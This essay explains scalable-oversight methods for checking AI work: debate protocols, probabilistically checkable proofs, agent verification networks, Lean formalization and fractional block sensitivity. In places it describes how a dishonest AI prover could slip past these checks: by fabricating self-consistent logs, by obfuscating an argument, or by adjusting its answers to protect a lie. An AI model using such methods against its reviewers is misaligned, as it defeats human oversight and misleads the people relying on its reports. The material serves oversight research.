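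Cycles cause another problem when the tables contain counts and each unknown can take many values. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) shows that, for any fixed acyclic pattern, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a consistent whole exists. For any fixed cyclic pattern, including the triangle, this decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

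### A report whose sections share definitions

Suppose an AI system writes a report on how often an agent fails, and a different person reviews each section. The report doesn't specify whether failure is defined broadly or narrowly, whether the figures come from the full logs or a filtered version, or whether they cover one month or three. Each reviewer works out which interpretations would make the figures in their section correct.

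| Section | Readings that make its figures correct |
|---|---|
| Test results | Broad definition and filtered logs, or narrow definition and full logs |
| Data | Filtered logs and three months, or full logs and one month |
| Comparison with an older agent | Three months and narrow definition, or one month and broad definition |
| Cost | Three months at the lower computing price, or one month at the higher price |

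No reading fits the whole report, although any two reviewers who compare notes will find one that fits both their sections. The broad definition requires filtered logs, filtered logs require three months, and three months require the narrow definition. The narrow definition leads back to the broad one in the same way.

The deletion test shows which sections carry the risk. It first deletes the computing price, because only the cost section involves it. The cost section then involves only the period, which also appears in the data section, so the test deletes the cost section too. The other three sections form a triangle, so one person needs to review their shared choices together. Three choices with two options each give only eight combinations to check, and all of them fail.

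An easier repair is to make the AI system state its definition, logs and period at the start, and have every reviewer use them. Whatever the system states in this case, at least one section will turn out to be wrong. If every piece gives a single definite value for each shared unknown, agreement between pairs is enough to make the whole consistent, even when the overlaps are cyclic, because each unknown then has the same value everywhere. The certificates for a spanning tree use the same principle when every node writes down the name of the root. This repair does not work when the shared unknowns are uncertain facts for which the sections can only give probabilities.

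### Filling gaps when some judges give no verdict

When some judges run out of time or lack the context to decide, overlapping checks can fill in the missing verdicts. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, model AI agents that check coupled subclaims, which are pieces linked by checks that cover several at once. One agent judges each piece alone and reports "correct", "incorrect" or nothing. Other agents check small groups of pieces, for example by testing whether all the pieces in a group are correct. They may also return nothing, and messages between agents can get lost. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that any verdict that arrives is right.

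The agents exchange results in rounds. If a group passes, all its pieces are correct. If it fails, at least one piece is incorrect, but the agents can tell which one only if they already know that all the others are correct.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik illustrate this with a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 contains a slip, writing 2*k* + 2*j* as 2(*k* + *j* + 1). The judges of steps 1 and 2 approve them, while those of steps 3 and 4 return nothing. There are three group checks:

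- The check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is correct.
- The check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails. Steps 1 and 2 are correct, so step 3 must be the flaw.
- The check on steps 2, 3 and 4 times out, but the agents no longer need it.

If the judge of step 2 had also returned nothing, the failed check could not have shown whether the flaw was in step 2 or step 3. Steps 2 and 3 would have formed a **stopping set**, a group of unresolved pieces in which no check can settle any member using only what the agents know about pieces outside the group. More rounds would not have helped, because some check would have had to settle one member while all the others were unresolved, which the definition rules out. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that the pieces still unresolved at the end are exactly the largest stopping set.

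When a check tests whether all its pieces are correct, a pass shows that they all are. With working checks, a stopping set can therefore stay unresolved only if every check on a member fails and also covers another piece that the agents do not know to be correct. That other piece may be unresolved too, or the agents may already know it is incorrect, which is enough to explain the failure.

### Predicting and removing unresolved clusters

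Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik adapt **density evolution**, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, to predict how many pieces will stay unresolved in a large network. The method tracks the probability *p* that a message about a piece is still unresolved after each round. The simplest case uses parity checks, which show whether the number of correct pieces in a group is odd or even. Suppose every check works and covers six pieces, every piece is in three checks, and judges give no answer on a fraction ε of the pieces.

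A parity check settles a piece if the other five pieces in it are known, which has probability (1 − *p*)^5. The piece's message to one check stays unresolved if its own judge returned nothing and neither of its other two checks settles it. The next value of *p* is therefore ε × [1 − (1 − *p*)^5]^2. If ε is 40%, *p* falls from 40% to 34%, then to 31%, and eventually to zero. If ε is 45%, *p* stops falling before it reaches zero, and about 32% of the pieces are never resolved. The threshold between these two outcomes is about 42.9%, so a small change in how often judges abstain can make a large difference.

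Checking whether every piece in a group is correct works better for confirming correct pieces than for finding incorrect ones, because a group with an incorrect piece never passes. In one calculation, 70% of the pieces were correct, each group had four pieces, and judges returned nothing 20% of the time. The unresolved rate fell to 9.5% for correct pieces but only to 12.9% for incorrect ones, the ones a reviewer most needs to find.

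Density evolution assumes that the network around each piece looks like a tree, so that the messages reaching a check are nearly independent. In simulations of networks with many short cycles, the unresolved rate was up to 4.7 times the prediction. These simulations followed the model's rules and did not involve real AI agents, so they don't show how often agents meet the model's assumptions.

Adding checks can remove stopping sets. In the proof, a new check on steps 1 and 2 alone would pass and confirm step 2. The earlier failed check would then show that step 3 is the flaw. More generally, added checks remove every stopping set of up to *k* pieces if, for each such set, at least one of them works and settles a piece in the set.

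A designer can also add checks at random. Suppose there are 1,000 small stopping sets, each random check has a 10% chance of being able to settle a member of any given set, and checks work 95% of the time. By Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's bound, 122 random checks are enough to keep the chance that any set survives to at most 1%. But in a large network, a check on randomly chosen pieces may have far less than a 10% chance of helping with a particular set.

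Adding checks is not always the best remedy. If agents cannot read each other's results, for example, the designer needs to fix the format. In a calculation with parity checks and judges who returned nothing 40% of the time, losing 10% of messages left 33% of pieces unresolved, while having 10% of checks time out left only 15% unresolved.

### Pieces that agree and are all false

A single wrong verdict can mislead the agents in this model. Suppose the judge of step 3 wrongly approves it and the judge of step 2 returns nothing. The check on steps 1, 2 and 3 still fails, so the agents conclude that step 2 is the flawed one. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik exclude confident errors of this kind from their theory. They also define a piece as correct if it meets the system's standard for it, so a program that passes its tests counts as correct even if the tests miss a bug.

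False pieces that agree with one another are harder to catch than wrong verdicts that conflict, because they give a reviewer no conflict to investigate. Every step of a calculation can follow from the line before it even if the first line contains a wrong figure. An AI system that invented a month of logs could use the same definition, data and period in every section of its report, and the report would pass every test of consistency, including one by a judge who read all of it.

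Nodes in a network can verify a spanning tree because they check their certificates against their actual edges as well as against each other. Reviewers also need to check some pieces against evidence that the report's author does not control, for instance by rerunning an experiment. Even then, they may all approve a false piece if they share a mistaken belief.

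## Checking a written-out argument by reading a few of its steps

A written-out calculation is a list of values, each of which follows from a few earlier ones. Suppose everyone accepts the starting figures and the rules for each step. If the last value is wrong, there must be a first wrong value in the list. The step that produced it must break a rule, because the earlier values it used are correct. A judge can see this by checking only that value and the few it depends on.

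Errors in the lines can cancel out and leave a correct result, so the split is exact only when the claim is that these 1,024 lines follow the rules and end in this figure. A defender can supply such lines if and only if the figure is correct, so the stricter claim adds no burden for an honest defender beyond writing them out.

### Cross-examination

In **cross-examination**, a debater called the defender writes out every step. A second debater, the challenger, names one step, and the judge checks only that one. The challenger wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise the defender wins. For the calculation of 1,024 steps, the judge reads a ten-bit step number and the values used in that step. The halving debate that Irving and colleagues describe also ends at a single step. It takes ten rounds, but the defender only has to state the midpoints instead of writing out every step.

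The defender must not be able to change other lines after hearing which one is under attack. A fixed written record prevents this. Another safeguard is to question separate copies of the defender that cannot communicate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits this idea to Barnes and Christiano. A copy that receives only a request for line 700 does not know which line is in dispute, so it has trouble adjusting its answer to protect a lie elsewhere. Creating such a copy of a language model only requires removing the earlier messages from its context.

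### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge reads to decide a debate. The debate is about the value of a yes-or-no function of *n* input bits. Two debaters, one arguing for each answer, take turns writing messages. The judge then reads individual bits of the input and the messages, choosing each one based on those already read. The **debate query complexity** of the function is the smallest number of bits, regardless of message length, that the judge can read and still always reach the right answer when the honest debater plays well.

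For an upper bound, they describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple rule such as "and" or "or". If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs at most log *s* + 3 bits, with logarithms to base 2. That is 23 bits for a circuit of 2^20 gates, or about a million. The debate is a cross-examination:

1. The defender claims that the answer is "no" and writes down the value of every gate.
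2. The challenger writes the 20-bit number of one gate. This should be a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or the final gate if the defender wrote "yes" there.
3. The judge reads those 20 bits, the value of the gate and the values of its two inputs.

If the true answer is "yes", the defender has either written "yes" at the final gate or broken a rule at some gate, so the challenger can name that gate. If the true answer is "no", an honest defender's gates are all correct, so the challenger has none to name.

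Shallow circuits allow a different debate. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns pointing to an input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads one pointer for each level of the circuit, plus that last bit.

The lower bound comes from counting. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so a judge who reads *k* bits can follow at most 2^*k* paths, which together reach fewer than 2^*k* positions. The verdict cannot depend on any input bit outside these positions. If every bit of an *n*-bit input matters, *k* must therefore be at least log *n*, which is 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only three bits.

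In their main theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the functions whose debate query complexity is at most proportional to log *n*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. PSPACE/poly also allows the computer a polynomially long note that depends only on the length of the input.

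One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length that a judge can decide with a circuit of polynomial size. The defender writes out the value of every gate in that circuit, and the challenger names one gate to check, so the judge doesn't have to run the circuit. Naming one of polynomially many gates takes a number of bits proportional to log *n*, so the judge reads very little.

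The other half starts from a judge who reads at most *a* log *n* bits, for some constant *a*, and so can reach at most about *n*^*a* positions. The debaters can skip every round that the judge never looks at, so the debate has polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can record which position the judge reads next in each case and the verdict. With this table as the note, the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

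For a million-bit input, the lower bound is around 20 queries, and the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that decides the debate. The paper's conclusion gives only the lower figure, and says it holds whatever the complexity of the problem. If the circuit has *n*³ gates, cross-examination needs 63 bits, which is still tiny compared with reading the whole debate. It may be hard to find out whether many problems need much more than the minimum. Proving that some problem in NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly, needs at least log *n* + 6 bits would also prove that its circuits have at least 8*n* gates, and the best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5*n*.

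### Debaters that can find any error

These results build on the 2018 proof by Irving and colleagues that debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* traces the idea back to Chandra and Stockmeyer, who proved an equivalent theorem about competing debaters in 1976.

A program with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2^100 steps before it repeats itself, far too many to write out. But 100 rounds of halving are enough to narrow the run to two neighbouring memory states, and the judge can check whether one leads to the other without seeing the rest of the run.

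But in the first round, an honest defender must know the state of the memory after 2^99 steps, and an honest challenger must know which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that they do. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed piece may take far more computation than creating the pieces did. The 2026 bounds rest on the same assumption, because they measure only how much the judge reads. If one of 2^20 gates is bad and the challenger can't find it, a random guess will hit it about once in a million attempts, so the judge will still read only 23 bits but almost always reach the wrong verdict.

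### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues drops this assumption. They model human judgment as an oracle that answers single questions. A task consists of *T* steps, some of which are questions for the oracle, such as whether a clause in a contract does what the client wants. The debaters predict the answers a person would give, and the judge can put the questions to the oracle directly.

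The debate is again a cross-examination. The defender writes out all *T* steps, including the predicted human answers. The challenger names one step, and the judge checks it. A challenger can find an error by redoing the steps one by one, which takes about as much work as doing the task. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge asks a constant number of questions however large *T* is. **Doubly-efficient debate** gets its name from these two savings. With this method, a person could supervise the drafting of a long contract by looking at a few sentences, even though a single misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars.

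People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose an AI system reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, and its instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. For one study, the defender predicts that three-quarters of human raters would see such a flaw. The debaters then generate a random number together to settle the answer. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they use the fractional part of the sum, so neither can control the result alone. If the challenger disputes the prediction, the judge asks many raters and compares the share who see a flaw with three-quarters.

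Small errors in these predictions can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if no prediction is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human answers then grows with *K*². For an arbitrary task *K* can be as large as *T*, and the protocol saves judgments only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. The proof shows how the number of answers scales, but nobody could run the protocol with the proof's constants. Even when *K* is 1, the judge has to detect a difference of one part in 600, and the formula calls for about 20 million answers to the disputed question.

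A larger drawback is that somebody must write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. Li and colleagues note that in a tree of width *q* and depth *d*, doubly-efficient debate reduces the judge's work to one question but still takes time proportional to *q*^*d*. For width 99 and depth three, the defender would have to write out 970,299 leaves, and the judge would look at one of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about the 2023 paper, adds that an AI system may solve a problem by learned shortcuts that no person can follow. A version with human-checkable steps may exist but be far too long to produce.

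If the AI's own argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 human-checkable ones, expanding only the disputed step would let the defender write 2,000 lines instead of a million. But the defender could then fill the 1,000-step version with answers that neither side knows how to verify, one of them wrong. The challenger might know that there is an error but not where it is, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

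### Proofs that spread an error everywhere

Cross-examination needs a challenger because a single bad step can be anywhere in the argument. **Probabilistically checkable proofs** don't need one, because the prover rewrites the proof with so much redundancy that a false claim produces errors throughout the text, and random spot checks are enough to find them.

A simple code illustrates the effect. It turns a list of ten bits into a table with one entry for each of the 1,024 ways to select positions from the list, including selecting none. Each entry records whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If two lists differ in one bit, their tables differ in exactly 512 entries, those for the selections that include that bit. Comparing one random entry reveals the difference half the time, and comparing ten misses it about once in 1,000 attempts.

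A dishonest prover could also write a table that matches no list. To catch this, the judge picks two selections at random and looks up their entries, along with the entry for a third selection made up of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two. In a genuine table, the third entry is odd exactly when one of the first two is odd and the other is even. A table that nearly always passes this test must be close to a genuine one. A full proof system also needs to test that the encoded list obeys the rules of the original proof.

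This table is exponentially longer than the list. The PCP theorem, which several groups proved in the 1990s, achieves a similar effect with a proof of polynomial length. It covers NP, the class of claims with reasonably short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The theorem gives a format in which every true claim has a proof that always passes, and any proof of a false claim fails with at least some fixed probability. The judge reads a constant number of bits, and three are enough to give some chance of detecting a false proof. If one check catches a false proof half the time, 20 independent checks miss it less than once in a million. Dinur later found a version in which the encoded proof is only slightly longer than the original.

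Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor extended this to debates by proving that every problem in PSPACE has a **probabilistically checkable debate system**, in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits of the debate. This does not contradict the lower bound of log *n*, because the judge also reads the whole question, which is not included in that constant.

Spot checks on a debate work only if the record of a lost debate differs in many places from that of a won one. In an ordinary debate, changing one bit of the record may reverse the result. Drucker calls a debate stable if, when the claim is false, the challenger can force a record that differs in a fixed fraction of its bits from every record that would win for the defender. Condon and colleagues had achieved something similar by making each debater repeat all earlier moves at every turn, but this makes the debate's length grow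 quadratically.

Drucker's debaters encode their moves with codes that protect a two-way conversation against interference. Schulman had shown that such codes can protect a conversation from an adversary who corrupts one bit in 240, while making it longer by only a constant factor. Braverman and Rao raised the tolerance to nearly one bit in eight. Since the debaters might break the rules of the code, they also hold a short debate about whether one of them followed it. At the end, the defender adds a probabilistically checkable proof that the record is a winning one, and the judge spot-checks the record and the proof together. The total length is nearly proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit.

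The encoding helps the judge but not the debaters. They still need unlimited computing power, partly because when Drucker wrote, nobody knew how to decode the messages efficiently.

### Why human answers do not fit the encoding

A random check exposes a false proof because the rules for every step are public, so the judge can tell what a correct encoding would look like. But no public rule determines how a person will answer a question. Suppose a calculation uses a million human answers, and the prover changes one from "no" to "yes" and correctly encodes the altered record. Every internal test will pass, because the record is what an honest prover would have produced if the person had said yes. The judge can detect the change only by asking that question. The result may depend on that one answer, yet without a challenger to point it out, the judge would have to ask most of the million questions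 to have a good chance of finding it.

The PCP theorem fails in general for computations that include such a black box. So does IP = PSPACE, the theorem that a single prover can convince a judge of any true claim in PSPACE. Debate still works because the challenger leads the judge to the one question that matters, and the judge puts that question to the black box.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for cases where a single prover is enough. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one truthful, which developers may not be able to count on. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that a general solution is impossible, so Chen, Kalai and Xi add assumptions.

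The first is that the computation is robust. It is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers change. The most efficient protocol then has three parts:

1. The prover lists every question and answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the whole list.
2. The prover shows, with another short cryptographic argument, that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation gives the claimed result when it uses the answers on that list.
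3. The judge names some positions at random. The prover reveals those entries, and the judge puts the questions to a person.

Wrong answers can change the result only if they make up more than a fraction ε of the list, and in that case the judge will probably find one after a number of checks proportional to 1/ε. If ε is 1% and more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 checks will fail to find a wrong one less than 5% of the time, whether the list has 10,000 entries or ten million. Li and colleagues note that this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few wrong pieces can flip the combined answer.

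The fingerprint binds only a prover that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds and more work for the judge. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the number of human judgments it needs also grows in proportion to the number of layers of such questions.

They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it does less against a dishonest prover. Suppose a result depends on one question out of 1,000, and the designer has three people answer each question. The prover now has to falsify two answers out of 3,000, which is a smaller fraction than one out of 1,000. Repetition makes the result robust only if the designer concentrates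 it on the questions that decide the result.

The other assumption is that the oracle's answers come from a polynomial of low degree. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so a lie about one answer makes the polynomial wrong at nearly all of them, much as in the table of odd and even counts. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point and checks that the two match there, using a single query to the oracle. Any database can be extended to a polynomial of low degree, so this could help a judge check work based on a very large database. It is hard to see how a person could serve as the oracle, since the random point will usually correspond to a mathematical blend of questions rather than a question anyone could ask.

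### Machine-checked mathematics

When the judge is a fast computer program, it can check every step, so nobody needs to choose which ones to check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each step of a proof. A Lean proof is therefore an exact split with the combining rule "all must be true", so the formal statement follows if every step passes.

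As with doubly-efficient debate, the effort lies in writing out the argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that human proofs skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier work, but Lean needs every step. AI agents have recently made this practical even for very long proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a complete machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are the mathematical description of symmetry, and all finite groups are built from simple ones. The theorem lists the finite simple groups, which form several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, or almost 2,900 lines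 for each published page.

Writing out every step exposed errors that human readers had missed or left uncorrected. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The most serious involved a broken step in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, that proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, proved it a different way.

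People still have to do some of the judging. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what they should ask before trusting a proof checked in Lean. The first question is whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. The kernel can also be faulty, and Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let an invalid proof through.

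Fermat's Last Theorem provides a small example. It states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 gives a counterexample. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

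The formal statement may also cover only part of the work. Xena reports that 290 of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily think the conjecture had been verified.

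Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. For the classification, that means checking about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem means, including the definitions of the sporadic groups. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully, and it describes the existence of Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

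That evidence guards against some mistakes. If a faulty definition had left a finite simple group off the list, the statement would be false and the agents could not have proved it unless Lean had a fault. But if a definition were too broad and added groups that don't belong, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true, and every step of its proof could pass.

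## How easily a few wrong pieces can flip the verdict

Cross-examination works because the challenger can point to the false step. But often a challenger can't tell which of the defender's answers is false, even if it knows all of them and understands how the argument fits together. How well it can do then depends on how many pieces must be false for the conclusion to be false.

Suppose a defender claims that most of 99 papers support a finding, and lists 66 of them as support. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the finding, so at least 17 of the 66 do not belong on the list. A challenger who knows nothing about the field and picks one of the 66 at random has a chance of at least about 26% of picking one of these. With eleven random picks, the challenger finds at least one at least 96% of the time.

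A list of exactly 50 papers is much harder to check, because a single false entry makes the claim false, and checking one entry at random finds it only 2% of the time.

The list helps the reviewer a great deal because one false entry is enough to show that the defender has got something wrong. Without a list, the reviewer could estimate the share of supporting papers from a random sample, but would need dozens of papers to tell 66 from 49 reliably.

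### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues extend this reasoning to any combining rule using a number called **fractional block sensitivity**, or ρ, which depends on the rule and on the defender's answers. A **sensitive block** is a set of pieces whose answers, if all reversed at once, would reverse the combined answer. With 66 papers on the list, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, and no set of 16 does.

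There are two ways to define ρ. One gives a weight *w*(*B*) to each sensitive block *B*, and the other gives a weight *t*(*i*) to each piece *i*:

- ρ is the largest possible total of the *w*(*B*), where no weight is negative and, for each piece, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.
- ρ is the smallest possible total of the *t*(*i*), where no weight is negative and, for each sensitive block, the weights of the pieces in it add up to at least 1.

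Each of these is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under constraints that are also sums. The second is the dual of the first, so by a standard theorem they have the same optimum.

The challenger should pick piece *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/ρ, where *t*(*i*) is the piece's weight in the dual. If the conclusion is false, the defender's false answers form a sensitive block. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so the challenger picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

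For the list of 66 papers, the best weights are 1/17 for each listed paper and zero for the other 33. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 listed papers, so its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the papers total 66/17, so ρ is about 3.9. The first program reaches the same total by spreading its weight evenly over all blocks of 17 listed papers, which proves that both solutions are optimal.

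Those block weights also describe the defender's best way to hide 17 false entries, which is to choose them at random from the 66. Each entry is then false with probability 17/66, so the challenger can't improve on that chance by choosing where to look.

If the rule is "all *q* pieces must be true" and the defender says that they all are, every piece is a sensitive block on its own, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ equals *q*. But if the defender says that the claim is false because piece 7 is false, the only sensitive block is piece 7, so ρ is 1 and checking that piece is enough. Under the same rule, a "yes" is therefore much more fragile than a "no" that names a false piece.

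Unequal weights help when some pieces matter more than others. Suppose all 99 papers rely on one dataset, so the claim also requires the dataset to be sound. This argument is not robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, because one wrong answer out of 100 can change the result. A challenger who chose evenly among the 100 pieces would examine the dataset only 1% of the time. The dual gives the dataset a weight of 1 and each listed paper 1/17, so ρ is 83/17, or about 4.9. With these weights, the challenger examines the dataset about 20% of the time, and the argument takes only slightly more work to check than without the dataset condition.

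### What the number measures

The idea comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm must read. *Quantum Certificate Complexity* (Aaronson, 2008) defined a closely related measure, **randomized certificate complexity**. A verifier receives a claimed input and can look up bits of the actual input. It must always accept if the two are identical, and reject at least half the time if the actual input would give a different result. The measure is the average number of bits it has to look up. In the example, the claimed input is the defender's list, and looking up a bit means reading a paper.

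Tal introduced fractional block sensitivity, as did Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan independently in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013). According to Kulkarni and Tal's *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2016), both showed that it equals Aaronson's measure up to a constant factor. In one half of the proof, the verifier looks up each piece *i* independently with probability *t*(*i*), making ρ lookups on average. It misses every piece in a sensitive block with probability at most 1/*e*, or about 37%. Of the 66 papers, it would read about four on average.

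Aaronson also describes a result by Raz and colleagues that questioning a prover further does not reduce the number of bits the verifier must look up. Once the defender has stated all its answers, more explanation cannot replace reading the papers.

An older measure, block sensitivity, is the largest number of sensitive blocks that share no pieces. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes that this is the first linear program with every weight restricted to 0 or 1. Block sensitivity can make an argument look far more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues give an example due to Tal, which can be restated with 20 people and the 190 pairs they form. The question is whether one person has met everyone else and no other pair has met. The defender answers "no" and says that none of the pairs have met.

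For the true answer to be "yes", the defender must be wrong about all 19 pairs that include some particular person. Those 19 pairs form that person's block. Each pair belongs to just two blocks, so all 20 blocks can have a weight of 1/2, and ρ is 10. Block sensitivity at these answers is only 1, because any two blocks share a pair, but one look is not enough. A challenger who checks a random pair has only a 10% chance of exposing the lie.

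Fractional block sensitivity also limits how often errors in the pieces can make the verdict wrong. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call a split **ρ-stable** if, whenever each piece is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. They prove that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. If each answer about a paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, the combined answer is wrong at most 3.9% of the time when 66 papers support the finding, but can be wrong 50% of the time when 50 do. These bounds hold however the errors are related. The error rate reaches 50% in the unlucky case where errors never coincide and each one flips the result by itself.

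### The debate, round by round

Li and colleagues build a debate around the challenger's odds. Before it starts, the parties agree on a combining rule, a depth *d* and a limit on ρ. The defender then answers the main question. Each round has three steps:

1. The defender splits the current question into *q* pieces and states an answer to each. If the combining rule does not turn these into the answer it is defending, it loses.
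2. The challenger calculates the fractional block sensitivity at those answers. If the result is above the limit, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws a piece at random, using the odds from the dual. The defender must defend its answer to that piece in the next round.

After *d* rounds the debate reaches a leaf, which the judge decides. The defender wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

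The defender commits to its answers before the draw, so it cannot move a lie to a piece that wasn't drawn. It doesn't have to write out the whole tree. With a width of 99 and a depth of five, it gives 495 answers in one debate, while the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves.

An honest defender always wins if it can find a split within the limit at every step and answer every piece correctly. The challenger only has to solve the linear program. That could be difficult for an irregular rule, since 99 pieces form 2^99 possible sets. For a majority rule it takes one division, because ρ is *s*/(*s* − 49) when the defender lists *s* of the 99 papers.

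Honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same class of problems, gives a weaker guarantee because the challenger's winning strategy may depend on how the defender lies.

The defender must answer every piece correctly, which is a strict requirement. Suppose it lists 66 papers and is honestly mistaken about three. The claim is still true by a wide margin, but in 11 debates of one round each, the challenger will draw at least one of the three about 40% of the time. The defender can protect itself by leaving out papers it is unsure of, because unlisted papers have a weight of zero and the challenger never draws them. Dropping six doubtful papers raises ρ from 3.9 to 5.5, so the claim takes more work to check but is safer to defend.

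### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose the defender's answer to the current question is false. The split is exact, so correct answers to the pieces would produce the correct answer to the question. At least one of the defender's answers to the pieces must therefore be false, and reversing exactly the false ones would reverse the combined answer. These false answers form a sensitive block, so the challenger draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. When that happens, the defender must defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round.

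After *d* rounds, there is at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance that the defender has already lost or is defending a false answer to a leaf, which the judge rejects. This bound holds for any strategy the defender uses, even if it splits the question differently each time.

A single debate may therefore be a weak test, but repeating it helps. An honest defender never loses if the judge is always right, so one loss is enough to reject the answer. A lie survives with probability at most 37% after ρ^*d* debates, and at most 5% after three times as many.

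If the defender claims 66 out of 99 at every level of a tree with depth five, ρ^*d* is about 880. Catching a lie with 95% probability takes about 2,600 debates, and the judge checks one leaf in each. At 15 minutes per leaf, that is about 660 hours, whereas judging all 9.5 billion leaves would take more than two billion hours.

Most of this saving comes from the margin in the defender's claim, which means that many pieces must be false if the claim is false. A challenger who ignored the list and chose evenly among all 99 pieces at each level would need about 6,700 debates instead of 880. The next table shows how much the margin matters.

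| Pieces the defender says are true, out of 99 | Fewest that must be false if the claim is false | ρ | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | about 10,800,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 65,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | about 4,800 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | about 110 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | about 30 |

One piece beyond the bare minimum reduces the number of debates needed at depth five by a factor of 29. Greater depth increases the number needed. With 66 pieces out of 99 at every level, it rises from about 880 at depth five to about 780,000 at depth ten.

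An experiment with a single AI prover and no challenger also illustrates the value of a wide margin. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) built computations that consult an image classifier between 256 and 67 million times. The classifier stands in for the human judge. The prover works out all the classifier's answers, and a verifier asks for a few of them and checks them with the classifier. Before each question, the verifier rewinds the prover to a saved state, so the prover's answer cannot depend on the verifier's other questions.

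Across this range of sizes, the verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, and the chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. Random checking can give that much assurance with 76 checks only if about 30% of the answers must be wrong before the result can change. Guan and colleagues chose computations with this property, so the experiment does not show how often real tasks have it. Checking saved running time only for computations with at least about seven million consultations. For the largest computation, it took an eighth of the time of running the computation directly.

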